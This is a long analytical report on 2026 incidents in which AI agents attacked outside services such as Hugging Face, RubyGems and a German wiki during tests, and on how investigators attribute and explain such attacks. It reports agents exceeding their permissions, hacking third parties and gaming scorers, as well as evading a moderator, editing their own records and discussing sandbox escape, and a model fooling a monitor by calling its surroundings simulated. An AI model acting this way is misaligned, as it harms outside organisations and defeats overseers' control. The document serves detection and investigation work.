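AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so ordinary web traffic would have looked normal. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. An agent that submitted the same code over an ordinary connection might have continued until the test ended. Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

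When someone challenged the agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The open-source project's maintainer refused the code but couldn't stop the agent, because the maintainer didn't control the machine it ran on. AISI could have stopped it but apparently didn't know about the dispute. A quick way for outsiders to report suspicious agents to the organizations that run them might have saved some time, though the maintainer would first have had to know whom to contact.

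### Thousands of public traces

OpenAI's agents posted openly on a German programming wiki called DseWiki for weeks. They first tried to edit a group of German wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24, according to tbreak. Willison gives the dates that follow. A human moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned them up as spam. Activity surged on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the following week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names that came last in the alphabet. Activity stopped on June 22, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

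The public learned of this on September 4, when the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the group found 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. Many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The wiki was largely dormant, so hardly anyone was there to read the messages, and the one person known to have dealt with them had good reason to think they were spam.

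Someone at OpenAI may have known much sooner. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the agents began posting. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22. If so, the company recognized what was happening within 29 days of the first successful post, and at least 74 of the 103 days between that post and September 4 were a delay in disclosure. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own but, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, disputes that their actions were hacking.

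On May 11, the security firm Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages on the RubyGems registry, and the next day a member of RubyGems' security team announced a major attack. RubyGems had to close new registrations for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. Most accounts date the first uploads to May 11, but TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* dates them to May 5, so detection took between a few hours and a week.

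Nobody publicly linked the attack to AI agents for another four months. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* described thousands of "attacker-controlled accounts", and OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* attributed the packages to "threat actors" with bot accounts. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in the name or author field, but that was a weak clue for anyone who didn't already suspect OpenAI.

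Recognizing the agents on the wiki gave researchers a reason to suspect that another group of agents was behind the RubyGems attack, which had puzzled its victims since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents on RubyGems had accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki and used the same methods to retrieve them. The Nightingale Collective published this finding on September 11, a week after its report on the wiki and 123 days after May 11. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had used RubyGems.

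### What a search of old records can miss

So far, only reviews of old records have uncovered break-ins that neither the victim nor the developer had noticed. These reviews can be fast, but they work only if someone has the right records, knows what to look for, and is willing to look.

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to go quickly through the test runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. It missed a group of runs that had also had internet access, including one that contained the January break-in. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Choosing where to search based on its beliefs about internet access was risky, because the incidents had happened in the first place due to Anthropic being wrong about which test machines were online.

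The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. People could not have done this review themselves, because even at ten minutes per transcript, which is very little for a run that may have lasted more than a day, it would have taken about 770 years of full-time work.

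The wider search was much more thorough, but it could still have missed harmful acts. Its first stage would discard any that left no sign of internet access, such as sabotage inside the company's own network. Its second stage relied on Claude's judgment, which can fail, as a separate test of Anthropic's monitoring shows. The monitor, which also used a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the PyPI incident, because the model being monitored kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed that model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

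The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), so this result alone can't rule out a miss rate of one half at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The test was also fairly easy, because the people who designed the search already knew what those four incidents looked like, and an AI that had falsified its records would be harder to find.

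METR (2026) said at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and AISI also began auditing its past tests. METR's result is reassuring only to the extent that its scan would have caught an incident, and Anthropic's first search missed a serious case even though it was large.

Developers can bring an incident to light only if they look for it and report what they find. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible explanations for why OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems about the attack before September. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to disclose it. In the first case, recognition would have taken four months even with the developer's records available. In the second, the date of public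 disclosure would be little help in estimating how long recognition took.

### Why the known delays are a poor sample

The delays in these cases depend heavily on when people started looking. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident and about three to find its April one, but it didn't search for either until late July, so the longer delay doesn't mean the January incident was better hidden. If the attack on Hugging Face had happened in October instead, both delays might have been about three months longer, even though the models would have done the same things.

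Where people searched also affected which incidents they found. Most of the known break-ins happened during hacking tests, which Anthropic searched first and which Irregular's mistake affected. But the agents that attacked RubyGems were filling out spreadsheets and writing reports, according to Engadget. Anthropic's wider search is some evidence against there being many serious cases outside hacking tests, at least at that company. Few others have described a search as large.

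The cases can't give a reliable rate of such behaviour either. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, while Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI had left internet access on and, in some runs, mistakenly led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within its limits. It also counted actions much less serious than a break-in, and experts could read its runs far more carefully than anyone could read Anthropic's.

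More cases came to light as people looked for them and companies changed what they published. On September 17, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By then, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They couldn't tie most of it to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki. One of the Nightingale researchers told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period covered in the group's first report, so the dates of the wiki case may change.

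Outside researchers can find only agents that leave public traces, and these agents were unusually easy to recognize. They named themselves after their developer, and one on RubyGems left a comment describing its own code as malicious. Agents that wrote less, or under ordinary names, could have used the same websites without anyone counting them.

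## Telling an AI acting alone from a human attacker

Without a developer's name like the one many agents left on the German wiki and RubyGems, investigators have three questions to answer:

1. Did an AI carry out the activity?
2. Which model was it, and whose account did it run on?
3. Did a person direct it?

Criminals, spies and activists now all use AI agents for hacking, so proof that an AI carried out an attack is weak evidence that no human was directing it. The freight company's administrator might establish that an agent made all eleven logins and still not know whether an extortionist had sent it.

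Each kind of evidence helps more with some of these questions than with others. The ratings here are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Evidence | Did an AI do it? | Which model and account? | Did a person direct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace and volume | Strong | None | Almost none |
| Style of commands | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Servers and network traffic | Weak | Moderate: may reveal the provider, but not the account | Weak |
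| Payment | None | Strong, unless someone stole the account | Moderate |
| Choice of target, and what happens to the stolen data | Weak | Weak | Moderate to strong |
| The AI provider's logs | Strong | Strong | Strong, if they include the instructions |

### Machine speed with people in charge

The best-known human-directed attack for comparison is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the campaign's discovery to mid-September 2025. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations at once, and that AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

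People did the other 10 to 20 percent, but this work may have left little trace in the victims' networks. If an operator chooses a target and reads the results outside the victim's network, the victim's logs contain only the agent's commands. Any of the 30 targets could therefore have seen much the same activity as Hugging Face did ten months later, even though people directed GTG-1002 but not the attack on Hugging Face.

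Since then, this way of working has spread well beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these five:

| Group | Who directed it | What the agents did | What pointed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking operators, probably working for the state | Rebuilt the group's tools whenever security products detected them | Targets in Ukraine's government and among drone makers |
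| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched for software flaws and collected documents around the clock | Interest in foreign governments and military doctrine |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | Extortion demands and a shop for stolen payment cards |
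| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days | Attempts to sell stolen data, and a stated wish to get an unreleased Claude model |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Helped the activist get into at least 14 of 42 targets | Political targets and a public leak site |

GTG-10007 is the clearest reason not to rely on pace to tell whether an AI is acting alone. Some of its agents kept working while their owners were away. Someone who saw them working at night and concluded that no human had sent them would have been wrong, even though nobody was at the keyboard.

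In 2020, the skill of an attack on FireEye helped the company conclude that a state was responsible. Anthropic now considers skill an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation, because a lone activist can run a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic's cases are not a representative sample, since it chose the most notable ones and sees only attackers who use Claude. But even a few of them show that speed and skill don't rule out a human director.

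### Targets and money

In the cases Anthropic describes, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. These choices are probably the best evidence a victim can see for itself that a human is directing the attack.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which all appeared to be connected with hacking tests and their solutions, according to the account that Schneier quotes. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as concluding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with that much access would normally look for something to sell, so an intruder that reads the answers to a hacking test and leaves other customers' content alone may well be taking the test.

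Even so, a person could have wanted those answers, for instance to inflate a model's score. GTG-50020 also shows that criminals attack AI companies for the models themselves. The lack of a ransom demand is also weak evidence of an AI acting alone, because spies don't send one. A demand for money wouldn't prove that a person was involved either, since a rogue AI might need to pay for computing power. A careful attacker can also choose targets to mislead investigators, as states have done with other kinds of clue.

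Payment records can also mislead. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day at a cost of about $75. That is around $2,250 a month, which a large company could easily overlook on its bill. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's stolen access key for roughly three weeks, and the French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. In both cases, the provider's billing records would have led first to an innocent customer. A rogue AI using a stolen key would leave the same records, and the customer might have to prove that it had not ordered the attack.

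### What people outside the AI companies can see

Bollinger and colleagues investigated whether people without access to an AI company's systems could detect an AI outside human control. They reviewed research on intelligence gathering, computer security and AI safety, and interviewed 14 unnamed specialists. They then listed 12 observable traces and rated how feasible and valuable it would be to monitor each one.

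The part of the study on behaviour is the most relevant to distinguishing an autonomous AI from one that a person directs. It proposes three kinds of evidence, which three of the specialists assessed:

- **Timing** came out as the least reliable. The study mentions an agent that worked on a public code site for 56 hours without a break, which a person could not do. But the specialists pointed out that an AI could keep office hours, or might simply divide its work into steps that looked normal.
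- **Decisions** were harder to judge. Single actions look much the same whether or not a person is in charge. Over a whole attack, an AI might do everything itself, where human criminals often buy passwords or tools from each other. It might also make strange choices that no sensible attacker would.
- **Output** came out as the most reliable. An AI might do far more than its task requires, or use the skills of a state intelligence service to achieve something trivial.

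The attack on Hugging Face, less than a month after the study, fits the last description well, because hundreds of agents broke into the company to pass a test.

The specialists trusted output as evidence because, they argued, human attackers have limited time and energy and so do no more than they need to. However, that argument applies mainly to people who do the work themselves. A person who directs agents doesn't have the same limits. The French-speaking activist built a search engine for tens of millions of personal records, with automated software tests, which is the kind of excess that the study associates with an autonomous AI. Excessive thoroughness may therefore be good evidence that an AI did the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked it to.

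Another approach is to monitor network traffic. A cybersecurity director said that the most capable systems need at least 8 to 16 specialized processors, so most agents have to send their requests to one of a few large providers. He called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It works best where agents are rare. The administrator would have good reason to investigate if the freight company's storage server suddenly began to contact an AI provider, but the same traffic would mean very little at a software company where every programmer uses an AI assistant.

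Only two of the 12 traces received high ratings for both feasibility and value: output that is excessive or out of proportion to its purpose, and transcripts that users post of AI systems behaving badly. In a collection of more than 183,000 such transcripts, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The transcripts help track how AI systems behave, but the people who posted them already knew they were dealing with an AI, unlike the victim of an anonymous intrusion.

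People can also pass for AI. The study mentions a social network for AI agents where humans apparently ran or directed many of the accounts. One software engineer thought it futile to look for technical differences between humans and AI agents, and recommended treating agents like human intruders. That advice is sensible for stopping a break-in, but following it would leave the possibility of a rogue AI unexamined.

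### Evidence split between the victim and the provider

The best evidence of whether a human was directing the AI is usually in the AI provider's logs, which the victim can't see. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of split evidence. The victim sees the harmful acts and where the traffic came from, while the provider records the requests to its model and the account behind them but may not know what resulted. Neither can connect an attack to an account without the other's help.

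The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a later version uses the Hugging Face attack as an example. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes a similar point by comparing the victim's account, from Hugging Face, with OpenAI's.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of records:

1. An authorized body, such as a police force, puts a distinctive marker in something the agent is likely to read.
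2. It records when the agent reads the marker.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to each AI provider.
4. Each provider searches its own logs for sessions in which the model received the marker, and identifies the accounts. It can then suspend an account or respond to a legal request for the owner's details.

The simplest marker is an invented reference code. In the researchers' tests, a search of the logs found every code they had planted in a conversation or in a server's response. But a malicious operator can use software to reword everything before the model receives it, which may remove the code. For such cases, the researchers use a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, that is unusual enough to narrow the search.

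They tested these combinations on simulated conversations, web pages and an AI agent that attempted 15 hacking exercises. In each case they planted five features and counted a session as a match if it contained at least three or four of them.

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
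| Found after an operator who knew the list of possible features changed them | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Changing the features also made the agent worse at its work. In separate runs with more features, the share of hacking exercises the agent solved fell from 39 to 17 percent and from 31 to 9 percent.

Even a low error rate can produce many mistaken matches. If a provider had 10,000 sessions running in the time window, an error rate of 3.6 percent would produce about 360 mistaken matches alongside the right one. A stricter rule for conversations reduced the error rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79 percent of the marked sessions. A search for features therefore gives investigators a list of possible matches, which they would need to check by other means. A unique code avoids this problem if it reaches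 the model unchanged.

A rogue AI might have no human operator to reword its inputs, in which case the simple codes might be enough. They might have worked for Hugging Face. Any long passage can serve as the marker if the agent read it and it appears nowhere else in the period searched, so the company could have sent providers an extract from one of its own files after the attack. If OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' accounts, it might have found the agents within hours. But Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, so it would have had to ask several providers.

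### Self-hosted models and uncooperative providers

The tracing protocol doesn't work for self-hosted models, and Chocron and colleagues don't claim that it does. If an AI has copied itself to other computers, or a person runs a downloadable model on private machines, no provider has a log to search. Bollinger and colleagues also found that such agents leave almost no traces for outsiders. Tracing is therefore weakest where people would most need it, since an escaped copy would be one of the clearest cases of a rogue AI in the strict sense.

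The protocol also assumes that providers are honest and willing to search. A provider could instead refuse, delay or falsely report that it had found nothing. A developer might be especially reluctant to search if it suspected its own model. Even a willing provider may have no logs to search, because some providers let business customers turn off logging of the model's inputs and outputs.

A failed search can still be informative. Suppose investigators think there is an 80 percent chance that an agent uses a cooperative provider, and that a search would find it 95 percent of the time if it did. If every provider reports no match, the chance that it uses a self-hosted model or an uncooperative provider rises from 20 to about 83 percent (0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05)). But that doesn't make a rogue AI likely, because people who want to avoid a provider's safeguards also use self-hosted models.

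Attackers can also divide their work between providers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a campaign against the Mexican government that combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each provider may then see only part of an attack, and that part may look harmless. GTG-1002 was easier to uncover because Anthropic could see the wider campaign.

A successful trace identifies an account, but investigators still have to find out whether its owner ordered the attack. The logs may settle this if they contain a request to break into the victim's network. If they contain only an ordinary task, such as filling in a spreadsheet, the agent may have started the attack by itself. But one session may not contain all the instructions. GTG-10007 saved its target lists and standing orders between sessions, so someone who read only one session could miss where a person had chosen the target.

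### What decoys can measure

A decoy system, or honeypot, imitates a real computer or database but has no legitimate users, so almost any visit is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building decoys that attract AI agents, and so learning how malicious agents behave in real conditions. They also urge organizations that already run decoys to start collecting data on agents, which suggests little such data exists.

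Decoys could show how often agents visit, how they work and whether either is changing. They could also provide some evidence of visitors' aims. If a decoy offered payment card records, government documents and free computing power, its operators could see which of these each visitor took. The operators could also put a tracing marker in every file. Software that records when someone opens a file would give providers the time window they need.

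A decoy cannot show directly whether a person sent the agent. Decoys also attract a biased sample, because criminals who scan the whole internet will find many of them, while an AI working quietly inside its developer's network will find only those the developer put there.

If 2 in 1,000 AI-run intrusions had no human director, a decoy would also need about 1,500 visits from AI agents to have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one with no human director (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Its operators would then have to identify which visit that was.

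### How much a clue is worth

The rarity of AI agents acting alone affects every investigation. Suppose that of 1,000 intrusions by AI agents, 998 have a human director and 2 do not. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the true proportion. Before considering any other evidence, an investigator should then put the chance that a particular intrusion has no human director at 0.2 percent.

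Let a be the probability of seeing a certain piece of evidence if there is no director, and b the probability of seeing it if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is no director becomes 2a ÷ (2a + 998b). The result depends only on the ratio of a to b:

| Evidence | How many times likelier without a director (a ÷ b) | Chance of no director |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely either way, as machine speed may be | 1 | 0.2% |
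| No sale or ransom demand, if 70% of directed intrusions lead to one and no others do | 3.3 | 0.7% |
| A strong clue | 50 | 9% |
| A very strong clue | 500 | 50% |
| Two independent strong clues | 2,500 | 83% |

A strong clue might appear in half of the intrusions that no human directed and in 1 percent of the others. If 2 of 1,000 intrusions were undirected, investigators would find the clue in 1 of those 2 and in about 10 of the 998 directed ones. Only about 9 percent of the intrusions with the clue would be undirected.

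An investigator who found this clue and assumed a human was responsible would therefore usually be right. This may be one reason Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" in July, when hardly anyone had heard of agents attacking a company without instructions. The first rogue AI could go unrecognized for some time even if investigators reasoned well.

Several clues can also look stronger together than they are. Speed, volume and thoroughness may all result from the use of AI agents, so an investigator who already knows that an AI did the work learns little more from them about whether a human was directing it. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the clues were independent would greatly exaggerate the chance of a rogue AI.

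The starting proportion matters as much as the clue. If 20 in 1,000 intrusions had no human directing them, the strong clue would raise the probability to about 51 percent instead of 9. The proportion is also much higher for alerts from a machine on which a company is testing AI agents than for alerts from a freight company's storage server, so the same clue should lead to different conclusions.

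Even 9 percent would justify asking the main AI providers to search their logs, since the effort of a search is small compared with the harm a rogue AI could do. Better estimates of the starting proportion would require security teams to record which attacks involved AI and whether anyone had directed it. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that teams don't currently record even whether AI was involved, because it doesn't affect the immediate job of stopping a break-in.

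## Accident, misuse or misalignment: establishing the cause

Once investigators know which AI carried out an attack and that no person directed it, they can rule out misuse, but they still have to determine whether the cause was an accident or misalignment. The remedies differ because correcting a network setting may prevent a repeat of an accident, but a misaligned model may do something similar wherever it next runs.

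Anthropic and OpenAI had detailed records of what their models did in 2026, but both changed their explanations. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. On August 26, it published its account of the misalignment behind the attack, 37 days after learning that its models were responsible. Anthropic took about 47 days to reach a similar conclusion about its own incidents. Even a company that controls the model can therefore take much longer to find the cause of an incident than to identify the model responsible.

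### Why Anthropic changed its mind

On July 30, six days after identifying three break-ins, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had fairly good reasons besides the misconfigured machines and the misleading instructions. The instructions didn't limit where the models could look for the secret they had to find. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website didn't prove that the company was real. Every model kept to its assigned exercise, and the newest one stopped on its own after recognizing that its target was real.

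In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they had explained away evidence, and for recklessness, because they had pursued a task even when this could do harm.

Some of the evidence was available in July, when Anthropic's first account reported that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that a system was real, and that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But the company had mostly accepted the models' explanations and had not yet tested them.

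In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and identified 79 percent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so only three times, after about 1 percent of its actions. It could therefore recognize the evidence, but usually interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

### Rerunning a model from a chosen point

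Anthropic's other main method was resampling. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, change some of the evidence the model has just seen, and let the model continue many times. They compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the change. For example, if the freight company's scheduling assistant had taken the engineer's password, its developer could rerun it from just before then with a notice that the password was private. If the assistant took the password just as often, ignorance of the rule would be a poor explanation.

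| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model | None, from the point where it had stopped | Stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns |
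| Internal research model | An invented name in place of the real company's | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | Always quit within four turns of losing its original target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established real business | Acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, mostly by only reading data |
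| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted |

The three models apparently went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real made little difference. The research model hesitated more and would have given up if its instructions had offered a way to. Mythos 5 is the most worrying case because signs that it might harm a real system changed what it wrote much more than what it did.

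The result for the research model also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July, which was that the model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran the same moment, the model usually didn't stop. If each block of ten further actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But the decisions may not be independent, in which case Anthropic says the model might have continued indefinitely.

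A model's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This suggests that a warning at the start of a long task may have little effect by the time it is needed.

The fourth incident, from January, looks more like an accident. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by mistake and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times. It still broke into someone else's system without asking permission. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others.

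### What reruns leave uncertain

Edited records never perfectly recreate the original situation. A rerun also starts partway through, so the model may be continuing the bad behaviour already in its record. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the responses from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between versions of the same test more than the exact percentages.

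Resampling doesn't depend on a model's account of itself, which is an advantage after the mistake in July. Even so, Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Resampling can show which evidence changes a model's behaviour, but it can't settle whether the model "knew" it was attacking a real company. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down.

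Anthropic also searched the training process for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but one decision probably contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one was trained on exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. A model can therefore be misaligned partly because of an ordinary management decision.

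### Three readings of the OpenAI case

Critics who blame human negligence point to the conditions OpenAI created. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it. It lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Tom's Hardware quotes the security expert Jake Williams, who called the escape a control failure. *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026) takes a similar view.

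OpenAI's findings support much of this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. These findings, together with the alerts that staff misjudged, largely explain how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them sooner. They don't explain why the agents attacked another company once they could, or why some of them refused.

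Others think the agents were taking their task too literally. The academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok, and the magazine says it pursued its objective far beyond what researchers had intended. The agents' reasoning partly supports this, since 97 of the 100 that joined the attack in its busiest hour were interested in how the test was scored.

The instructions told the agents to use one particular flaw and said that other approaches would fail, so "too literally" isn't quite right. The agents pursued a passing score at the expense of the instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that many of them recognized the attack as out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

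Investigators also disagree about what the agents hoped to find when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that most wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. In their analysis, this was the main motive of about 60 percent of the 100 agents, compared with roughly 30 percent for finding solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had already worked out the expected answers by a shortcut, but they thought the scorer would reject answers obtained that way. In fact, OpenAI's scorer never checked how answers were obtained.

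The third reading is that the case is evidence of dangerous misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain as ordinary cheating. Agents gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn from their experiments, and some later collected access that might be useful to the group. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found no more than six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of the six alerted anyone.

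Nobody has shown that the agents wanted power or survival for its own sake, which would be the most alarming version of this reading, and there is also evidence against it. Some agents refused to take part. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The group's projects were still mostly aimed at passing the test.

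Negligence and misalignment both seem to have been necessary for the attack. OpenAI similarly concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. It is harder to tell whether the misalignment is limited to impossible tests with the safeguards off, or would lead a similar model to act against people in other circumstances.

### What evidence would separate the readings

Each reading predicts something different about what would happen if people changed the conditions.

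| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages and alert records | Whether staff and managers knew enough to be negligent |
| Reruns with only solvable tasks, or an easy way to quit | Whether the agents attacked mainly because they had no acceptable way to fail |
| Reruns in which nothing more can improve the agents' scores | Whether they would still collect access, and so wanted something beyond the test |
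| The same model doing ordinary work | Whether the problem extends beyond hacking tests |
| Earlier versions of the model from its training | Whether training taught or strengthened the behaviour |

The best available evidence on these points is about training. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. In some cases training had rewarded the model for getting around its limits, which probably made it more likely to do so again.

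Anthropic's experiments also support the idea that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the OpenAI case, with a task that an agent could complete only by attacking a fake Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested attacked it, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. However, Anthropic's models may differ from OpenAI's, and Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy in its simulation.

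OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, which is some evidence that the problem depends on the setting. But if those controls work mainly by telling the model to stay within bounds, the tendency may remain without them. Rerunning the main model on ordinary work without the controls would be more informative. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

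### The limits of the METR and Redwood inquiry

The most detailed outside account of the agents' motives comes from two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI didn't pay them for the assessment.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. The inquiry could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did and wrote, but it had little chance of determining whether the cause was negligence or dangerous misalignment.

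OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted otherwise.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out. The investigators took the percentages for the agents' motives from this analysis and had no time to check them carefully. Some agents had also altered parts of their own records, and the investigators can't be sure they noticed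 every change.

Many of the account's main findings rest on messages and actions that people could check directly, so none of this makes it unreliable as a whole. Its conclusions about why the agents acted are less certain.

### Rebuilding incidents with and without the suspected cause

Resampling requires access to the original model and its records, which outsiders rarely have. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tried a method that needs only a public report. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard reported as the cause, and the other, the matched control, is as similar as possible but lacks that hazard. The researchers then run current AI agents in both.

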